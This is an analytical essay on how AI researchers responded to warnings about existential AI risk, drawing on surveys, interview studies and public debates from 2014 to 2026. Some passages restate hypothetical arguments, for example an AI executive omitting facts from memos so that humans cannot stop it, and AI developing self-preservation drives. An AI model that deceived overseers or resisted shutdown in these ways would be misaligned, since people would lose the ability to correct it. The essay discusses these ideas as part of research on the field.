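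The label "philosophy" was partly a snub and partly a real complaint about method. Dietterich's question would have been just as awkward for a computer scientist. Computer scientists had also considered the warning among themselves and set it aside some years before the book, when an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI met at Asilomar in California. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term control, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe. The panel nevertheless decided that near-term problems deserved the attention. Bart Selman, one of its organisers, summed up the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

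### The physicist, the billionaire and the press

Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in January 2015 he pledged $10 million for research on keeping it beneficial. Later that month Bill Gates said he was concerned too.

Researchers could easily reply that none of these people worked on AI. In January 2015 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called human enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). When Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak expressed similar worries that spring, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused him, along with Musk, Hawking and Gates, of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something he didn't understand. Newspapers made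 the reply even easier by illustrating the subject with pictures from *The Terminator*.

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, written for Slate Star Codex in May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that the demand for credentials kept changing. He recalled that around 2007 people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed in AI risk. When Hawking, Gates and Musk did, the objection became that no real experts agreed. Alexander then listed ten living researchers who had made strong statements, among them Shane Legg of DeepMind, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading developer of neural networks, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. The list is a good answer to that objection, but not all ten were worried. Alexander also counted researchers who expected superhuman machines soon, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who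 welcomed such machines as humanity's heirs.

The best-known line of the period came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. The site Fusion interviewed him in late February 2015. Siegel (2015) linked to the piece on the 27th, and a copy survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. When the interviewer brought up Musk and Hawking, Ng explained why he did nothing to prevent AI from turning evil: "I don't work on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, and the problem would then be pressing, but working on it now was not productive. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he worried more about job losses.

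In that first version, Ng was talking about how he spent his own time. He soon began using the line to criticize other people's worries. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference on March 9, 2016, according to Fortune (2016). He also wrote in a Quora answer that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" (*Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*).

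Krakovna (2015) reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that at NeurIPS in December 2015, Ng said long-term safety research wasn't his cup of tea but someone should be doing it. In the same session, he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, having previously used Mars in the comparison. He mainly argued that nobody can forecast anything more than five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics on the same panel, pointed out that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years can't rule out human-level AI in twenty.

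### The textbook author

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had begun speaking about the danger of AI by 2013, on a panel at one of the field's main conferences. In April 2014 he wrote an early and widely noticed article about it with Hawking and others. A computer scientist therefore supported Hawking's public warnings almost from the start, though people who complained about ignorant celebrities seldom mentioned this.

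On his website, Russell argued that AI was likely to succeed, that unconstrained success would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that the field should ask what it could do now to get the benefits without the risks. He told fellow researchers a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story is a fair reply to anyone certain that a breakthrough is far off, but it isn't evidence that one is near, since many predicted breakthroughs never came.

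According to Krueger, people in Montreal dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition of programming knowledge and logic into machines by hand. Krueger's account is the only direct evidence for this, but it is plausible. Deep-learning researchers had just proved much of the older field wrong about neural networks, and a senior figure from that field would have had less authority with them than his textbook suggests. Some journalists made the same distinction. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) quoted experts chosen for their background in machine learning and deep learning, including Bengio and LeCun, and called such people "genuine A.I. researchers".

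Russell said that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously, but he didn't name them.

### What Etzioni's poll measured

In March 2016, at Etzioni's request, the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question was, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" It used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

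Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, went much further than the survey question. The article lists the potential risk of superintelligence among valid concerns about AI, and disputes only that superintelligence is in sight.

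Russell had taken part in the survey and had answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence threatened humanity. If expecting superintelligence to arrive late meant seeing no danger in it, as Etzioni had reasoned, then even Russell and Bostrom saw none, since Bostrom also thought the usual forecasts put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

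They were right, because the poll measured timing. It is evidence about risk only for the 20 fellows who answered "never", since people don't fear a machine they think will never exist. The other 60 could have held any opinion about the danger. Hinton was among the 44 respondents who gave their names. His answer isn't public, but in 2015 Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", so he presumably chose "more than 25 years". When Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control such an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Yet Etzioni's headline included him among the experts who saw no threat.

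Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figure. They cited the Müller and Bostrom poll, in which more than half of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a bad outcome at least a 15% chance. But the 15% figure combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad", and the same group's average for "extremely bad" alone was 8%. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues was a better test because they asked about timing and outcomes separately. Their respondents thought advanced AI was decades away but didn't rule out a disastrous outcome.

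Whether a date beyond 2041 is a reason to wait depends on how long the preparation takes. Two advocates of safety research had made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did, but thought that making them safe would take several decades of work. Etzioni's poll could not rebut that argument, because he asked about the date but not about how long the preparation would take.

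Etzioni answered on November 2, 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He welcomed what he took to be agreement that claims about risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not specifically address the complaint that his data weren't about risk, saying only that he and his critics differed on many details and "time will tell".

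### Did the publicity help?

Many researchers thought the headlines were doing harm, and some who cared about safety agreed. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed to see reporters turn the institute's letter into a story about superintelligence. Khatchadourian found that the polarised atmosphere made it hard to take a middle position in public. Research funding was also at stake. During the Phoenix conference, someone at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer noted that this might not make researchers look more kindly on the people raising these concerns. In the view of those who criticised the headlines, hostile publicity delayed acceptance by tying a serious question to people and images that researchers despised.

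Krueger thinks the opposite, that his colleagues would happily have ignored the subject and took it up only because they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio started the Montreal thread after going on the radio to answer the scare, which fits this view. So does the NeurIPS symposium at which Ng mentioned Alpha Centauri. Its announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), urged the machine-learning community to engage with public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as had happened to genetic engineering. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account of another meeting, reports that most of those present discounted superintelligence but wanted to prevent accidents with near-term systems, partly because accidents would frighten the public and dry up funding.

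*The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reported that by the end of 2015 many researchers still weren't worried, but most acknowledged that it was better to consider safety sooner rather than later. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had an incentive to report success, but Ng's remarks at the symposium and Bengio's interview the following month support her account.

There is better evidence that publicity helped concern about advanced AI spread than that it caused delay. The Asilomar panel had discussed the same danger quietly, among respected insiders, and little came of it. After a year of headlines, Bengio, Ng and LeCun were debating it in public, and researchers who might once have dismissed Musk's funding were applying for it. Deep learning also took off between the two episodes and made advanced AI seem less remote, so the comparison is imperfect. But the evidence that publicity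 caused delay consists mostly of researchers' complaints about it, and several of those researchers had conceded within a year that somebody ought to study the problem.

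## What happened when researchers were given the argument directly

In 2015 and 2016, most researchers learned of the warning through headlines, and many reacted to Elon Musk or the Terminator as much as to any argument about AI. Later, a few people explained the argument to researchers one at a time, or gave them something to read, and recorded their responses.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, according to the project's website, *Interviews*, and found the other five through recommendations.

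The invitation offered payment for a conversation about the future of the field and didn't mention AI safety, so nobody could have refused out of dislike for that subject. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference authors still accepted, and thought that those who did were unusually sociable, had time to spare or wanted the money. They were also young, with 38 doctoral students and only three full professors among the 97.

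Gates described the progress from AlexNet to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-generating model, and asked whether it would ever lead to systems general enough to replace all human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. This was the interviews' loose definition of AGI. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said such systems would come, though only about a third of them expected this within fifty years.

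Gates then put two arguments to them, using the example of the AI chief executive, whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The alignment argument is that nobody knows how to turn such wishes into something a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system will pursue something a little different from what its designers meant, which is dangerous.

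The shutdown argument was instrumental convergence, presented without that name. In it, an AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and notices that some of them fail because people stop it. If the humans want a one-page memo, the AI can leave out whatever would make them say no.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called that one valid at some point. These counts are generous because anyone who ever said "valid" was counted as accepting the argument, even if they also said the opposite. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both within the hour. One person, who knew what the project was about, did most of the coding, and nobody checked all of it.

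The most common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, that humans have alignment problems too, and that testing would catch failures before release. Some people said designers would choose a better objective, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system that way and that humans or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and eleven thought other large-scale dangers were worse. Few of these objections come from misunderstanding the argument. In most, the researcher accepts that a badly designed system could misbehave but denies that anyone would build or release one.

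### From hearing the argument to acting on it

In late July 2022, five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new in their work. The email also asked for permission to publish their transcripts, and Gates left out eleven people who had already given it. Eighty-two people answered, of whom 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

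The interviews can be set out as a funnel, in which many people hear the message, fewer accept it and fewer still act. But each percentage that Gates published has its own denominator. The last column below uses all 97 people as the denominator each time, so it counts anyone who wasn't asked or didn't answer as a "no".

| Step | People | Out of | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | about 73 | 96 | 75% |
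| Had heard of AI alignment | about 39 | 96 | 40% |
| Said at some point that AGI would come | 73 | 96 | 75% |
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 | 95 | 57% |
| Called the shutdown argument valid at some point | 55 | 91 | 57% |
| Might be interested in alignment research | 13 | 55 | 13% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 | 82 | 43% |
| Reported a new action at work | 12 | 82 | 12% |

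Awareness, the first stage of uptake, was far from complete in early 2022. About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of alignment, and some of those who knew the term "AI safety" were probably thinking of self-driving cars.

The people in each row of the table are not a subset of those in the row above, so the table is not a funnel. Of the 82 people who answered the follow-up email, 30 had accepted both arguments. Fourteen of these 30 reported a lasting effect and five reported a new action. The other seven new actions came from people who hadn't accepted both arguments.

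Expressions of interest predicted action even less well. Thirteen people had said they might work on alignment, usually if they could first learn more or find a specific question to work on. Eleven of them answered the question about new actions, and all eleven said no. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) calls this strange and suggests that people had taken the question to be whether they had room for a related project. The result may also be chance. If interest made no difference, all eleven would still have said no about 15% of the time.

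Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so the 51% who reported a "lasting effect" can't be read as the share who became more worried. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. A researcher who spent an hour with a well-informed advocate and found that his objection held up may have reported that as a lasting effect too.

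At the end of the interview, Gates asked 58 of the participants whether they had changed their mind about anything. Twenty-four said yes, and they were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later. None of those who said no later reported taking a new action. But Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share of all participants who did was lower than 24 in 58.

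Participants gave all these answers to the person who had conducted the interview and paid for it, so they had some reason to be kind. There was also no comparison group, and some participants would have changed their views about AI over five months even without the interview.

The interviewer probably mattered too. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the work to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, regardless of how good the arguments are. Being friendly, knowing the subject and coming from Stanford all seemed to help. A colder or less credible advocate might have got worse results with the same script.

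Twelve of 97 people is still a lot for one conversation, if they really did something as a result. Nearly all of the twelve had never heard of alignment before the interview. An hour with Gates would have added less for people who already knew about it.

### Conversations in Tübingen

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen in Germany, had been having similar conversations for several years without a script. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) estimates that he had between 100 and 200, depending on whether chats in front of a poster count, mostly with other doctoral students. He reports impressions and gives no tally of outcomes, and he may have remembered the good conversations better because he wanted them to go well.

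Most researchers were more open to the argument than he had expected. Many thought AI safety meant fairness or medical AI, and they found it much easier to imagine a government using AI for surveillance than a system with goals nobody had intended. After some discussion, they usually agreed that the worry about unintended goals was less crazy than it had sounded.

How he began made a big difference. When he started with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously, and he thinks they suspected him of wanting attention. He sympathises, because he reacts the same way when someone tells him that fertiliser will end civilisation and he can't see how. When he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what goes on inside a neural network, people became interested. Many of these conversations still turned to extinction, but only after half an hour.

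A reader objected that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans. He replied that tone mattered as well as order. He said people would listen to someone who told them that there were plausible arguments for extinction and that experts were highly uncertain, but that "We're all gonna die" was clearly less persuasive. David Krueger's remark to his labmates in Montreal, that superhuman AI would eat the earth, was an extreme example of what Hobbhahn advised against.

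Other advocates have found that the best opening depends on the listener. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, a teacher who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics reported that those on the left responded more to arguments about bias, unemployment and concentrated power, and libertarians more to arguments about censorship and the military. The teacher also found conservatives surprisingly open to talk of extinction. One person's impressions of a few dozen colleagues can't establish this, but they are a reason to doubt that a technical opening works best with everybody.

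Even people who told Hobbhahn that AI safety was a really big problem, and who knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. More often they looked for a way to describe their existing project as safety research, which he admits he had done himself. He stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers worried and suggested safety work close to what the listener was already doing. For example, someone who trained systems by reward could study how to design better rewards. He also learned to send papers rather than blog posts, which doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take seriously.

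In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive, and that more of them than he had expected were spreading the message or changing their own behaviour, though probably still fewer than one in ten. By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his one-in-ten figure is a guess about those groups and isn't comparable with Gates's 12 researchers out of 97.

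Hobbhahn found professors and postdocs the most dismissive, though he had talked to only a handful of them. He suggests that their status depended on their existing field, that they had little reason to defer to a doctoral student, and that they had seen many waves of hype come to nothing. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022), which reanalyses AI Impacts' 2022 data, also finds more concern among researchers with five years' experience or less.

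Nothing in Gates's interviews suggests that weaker researchers were more likely to accept the argument. If anything, the researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more heavily cited work and to come from higher-ranked universities. Age made little difference. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns will be due to chance.

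Arkose, a nonprofit that followed on from Gates's interviews, held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is a far better result than Gates or Hobbhahn achieved, but the percentage depends on who filled in the feedback form. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Arkose stated that 52% had filled it in.

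After 223 calls, Arkose reported that 115 people had sent feedback and that 77% of them said the call had sped up their involvement. That is about 89 people, or 40% of everyone called. Their most common estimate was that the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months, and three people described a significant change of direction. People who accept a call from an AI safety organisation are probably interested already, so Arkose mostly measured whether a conversation helps interested people get involved sooner. It has since closed for lack of funding.

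### Which texts researchers liked

Gates also tested written arguments, this time with the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they gave about 28 randomly chosen conference authors eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

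The researchers' favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews came second, and an essay by the language-processing researcher Sam Bowman, addressed to his colleagues, came third. Pieces by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and by Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. A talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, ranked lower, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems would seek power came last.

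Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written for them by other machine-learning researchers, and dislike philosophy. In written comments, participants asked for evidence and for arguments from people who worked on AI, and complained about speculation and the emphasis on fear. Yet Christiano's, Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular in the effective altruism movement, and Gates and Burns thought highly of all three. Advocates who sent colleagues whatever had persuaded them probably often chose material that didn't suit those readers.

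Steinhardt has described the two styles as the engineer's and the philosopher's. In his account, an engineer starts from problems that existing systems have and asks which will get worse. A philosopher starts from a very advanced system and reasons about what it would do, using thought experiments about behavior that no existing system is capable of. In this sense, the chess robot that resists being switched off is a philosopher's example, and a trained program that goes to the wrong place to collect a coin is an engineer's.

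Several readers of the results objected that participants may not have been choosing between styles, but may have preferred texts that made no alarming claims. Steinhardt's posts argue mainly that AI systems change in kind as they grow, and hardly mention alignment or extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. Gates and Burns asked how much people agreed with each text but not how far it had changed their minds. This gave uncontroversial texts an advantage, and even a good article on an unrelated subject could have scored highest.

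This objection holds for Steinhardt, but it doesn't explain why Gates's talk came second. That talk is about alignment and extinction throughout, yet its mean rating for liking was 5.4, compared with 5.7 for Steinhardt. One reader calculated that a gap at least that large would occur about 29% of the time if there were no real difference between them. So researchers would sit through a 48-minute talk on the danger and rate it highly, at least when much of it was about what other researchers thought of the arguments.

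Another reader suspected that the writers' status explained the results. The participants knew who had written each text, and a claim that seems deep from a Berkeley professor can seem speculative from a stranger. The reader proposed swapping the names, which would be a good experiment, but Gates doubted there would be the money or the access to researchers to run it. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Gates was not an AI researcher and came second, while Russell, the most famous author on the list, finished in the middle. Gates's ranking may have been helped by the participants knowing that Gates was running the study and hadn't paid them yet. Gates thought this made little difference, since people seemed happy to be critical.

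The order of the texts is perhaps a worse problem. Everyone read all of them in the same order, and the two least popular, by Carlsmith and Cotra, came straight after the most popular, by Steinhardt. This may have hurt their reception.

In both the trial and Hobbhahn's conversations, researchers responded better to technical problems than to talk of extinction. Cotra's piece did poorly in the trial, but Hobbhahn found that detailed explanations of how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in conversation. He named hers as an example, though he may have meant a different piece. If it was the same argument, it may work better in conversation because a listener can interrupt when a step sounds wrong, while a reader can only give it a low mark.

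Neither source shows that presenting the argument in technical terms makes anyone more worried about extinction. It may lead researchers to work on a related problem without accepting the larger claim. That is a success for someone whose aim is legitimacy, but one reader of the trial worried that people who had heard only the gentle version might work on things that matter less for survival.

### Tools and agents

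Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, built a survey from Gates's interview transcripts. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of them, and turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. About ten others were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through his own fellowship programme.

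Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He found that answers tended to fall into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

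The outlooks are tendencies, and many people held parts of both. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, since someone can think a danger is real and also think that people exaggerate it.

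Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Of the experts, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract of his paper wrongly reports that only 21% had heard of it.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
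| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning, and Field included them for comparison. Empirical risk minimisation is the principle of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, and it underlies much of the field's theory. If 43% of the respondents knew no more than the name of that, their ignorance of a term coined by a philosopher is less damning. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.)

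Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives toward self-preservation and control, but only 21% were familiar with the term "instrumental convergence". So at least 30% believed something close to instrumental convergence without knowing much about the term.

Field then randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. One was by Russell, and another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a famous warning about technology in general. A third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

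Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to say that the readings had any effect. People found Russell's passage the most convincing. One complaint about the readings in general was that they had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people got past the readings into the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text. An experiment of that size would reliably detect a large change of opinion but could easily miss a modest one. Field may be right to suggest that people's resistance to such different texts shows how firmly they hold their outlooks, but the readings took less than five minutes, and few people would give up a settled view on anything in that time.

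### Does unfamiliarity make researchers sceptical?

In Field's survey, the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some of the scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, advocates can hope to reduce it through better teaching.

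Researchers who knew about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The sample included ten or so safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and almost all reject the idea that the risks are overstated. On plausible assumptions about how well they knew the term, the gap between them and everyone else would by itself produce most of the correlation.

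Worry may also come before reading. Piotr became concerned in 2023 after using a chatbot for some weeks, having read nothing on the subject. Suppose he then spends his evenings reading about AI safety. A survey the following year would record him as worried and able to define instrumental convergence, and his reading would look like the cause of his worry. A colleague who thinks the subject is silly stops reading the first article after two paragraphs, and would be recorded as a sceptic who is unfamiliar with the arguments.

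The reanalysis of AI Impacts' 2022 data in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* has the same difficulty. It shows that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or above, but this could be because people think more about things that frighten them.

Alternatively, expecting AGI could lead researchers both to read about its dangers and to fear them. Someone who thinks it will never arrive has no reason to do either. Gates found that researchers almost never took the arguments seriously unless they believed AGI would come, and that nobody who ruled it out was interested in alignment research. Hobbhahn likewise noticed that the academics who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform the world soon.

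Gates's interviews are a better test than the surveys of whether unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone, including people who had never come across them. Of the roughly 57 researchers who had never heard of alignment, 30 (about 53%) called the alignment argument valid, compared with about 64% of those who had heard of it. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a large majority of the newcomers should have accepted the argument once they heard it.

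Some researchers had no view only because nobody had told them the argument, and about half of these found it reasonable once they heard it. But 40 of the 95 who responded never called it valid, even after a sympathetic expert patiently explained it, and more than a third of those who already knew about alignment also rejected it. Explaining the argument evidently leads people to consider it when they otherwise never would have, but it doesn't persuade most of the remaining sceptics, at least not within an hour.

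Awareness also seems to have spread faster than agreement. In early 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment, while 70% of the academics in Field's survey knew at least a little about it. The two samples differ, and Field's invitation may have attracted people who already knew the subject, but a change that large is probably real. In AI Impacts' surveys, meanwhile, the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

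Nobody seems to have run a proper test of the argument's effect. It would involve recruiting several hundred researchers who had never heard the argument, randomly assigning half to a long conversation about it and half to an equally long one about something else, and asking all of them for their estimates a year later. Gates talked with researchers about the argument but had no comparison group, and Field used random assignment but gave participants only a few minutes of reading.

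The Forecasting Research Institute studied people who had plenty of time to consider the question, though most of them were not machine-learning researchers. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to work out why they disagreed. The eleven in the concerned group, all specialists in a relevant subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The eleven sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The sceptics had volunteered for a project about this disagreement, so it is unlikely that their figure was low because nobody had explained the argument to them.

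## Why informed researchers rejected or set aside the concern

Many of the researchers who dismissed the warning understood it. When Stuart Russell complained that people had explained instrumental convergence "in very simple terms" to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, LeCun replied in 2019 that he understood it but that it would matter only in "a fantasy world".

Andrew Ng was less certain. In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he did not see how AI could cause human extinction, but that out of respect for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio he would ask people who did. He also cited Chris Manning, a language-processing researcher at Stanford, who said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community didn't share the worry. The surveys only partly support Manning's claim, since 58% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

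In 2016 almost no experiments supported the concern about advanced AI, so scientists who withheld belief were applying the usual standard of evidence. Their slowness to accept the concern may therefore have been sound judgement, depending on how good their objections were and how well those objections have held up since.

### AGI is too distant to study usefully

LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in April 2017 that machines as intelligent as people were still decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). Distance alone is a weak objection, because preparation might take decades too. His better reason was that nobody knew what such a machine would look like. He wrote in the 2019 exchange with Russell that until there was a visible path to one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Starting early would not have helped anyone in 1850 make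 jet airliners safe.

Russell answered that ordinary AI already had the problem. Researchers usually gave a system a fixed objective and assumed it was the right one, as when social media companies set their software to maximise clicks. Researchers could study what goes wrong with fixed objectives without waiting for AGI.

Confident forecasters on the worried side have also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. By 2025, Prospect reported, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. But the date by which surveyed researchers expected advanced AI moved about 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023.

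By 2026 few sceptics relied only on the argument that advanced AI was far off. That autumn the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligent machines and that many technical innovations are still missing. A reader replied that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in the year and had completely solved it by September. LeCun also still sees limits in the mainstream approach, and discussed them with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (Manyika, 2026).

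Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a version of the objection that doesn't depend on slow technical progress. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and argues that its effects will come slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt and adapt to new tools. The case of the radiologists fits this argument well. By May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson was treating whether AI is "normal" as the question underlying the whole debate (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026).

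In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. This protects the thesis from hype, but also means that news about capabilities can hardly count against it. They do make some predictions that could prove wrong, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) fairly objects that effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start, such as the one in radiology, does not show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

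### The argument is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because research today can't show whether the war will happen. They consider misalignment the same kind of risk as the asteroid because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to be false.

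The definition is useful, but calling a risk speculative is a poor reason to neglect it. Astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by observing the asteroid more closely. If research can show whether misalignment is a real danger, that is a good reason to do the research, though perhaps not to stop building AI in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that a risk should get low priority because it is speculative. The two sides disagree less here than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want research on AI designs that are less prone to misalignment.

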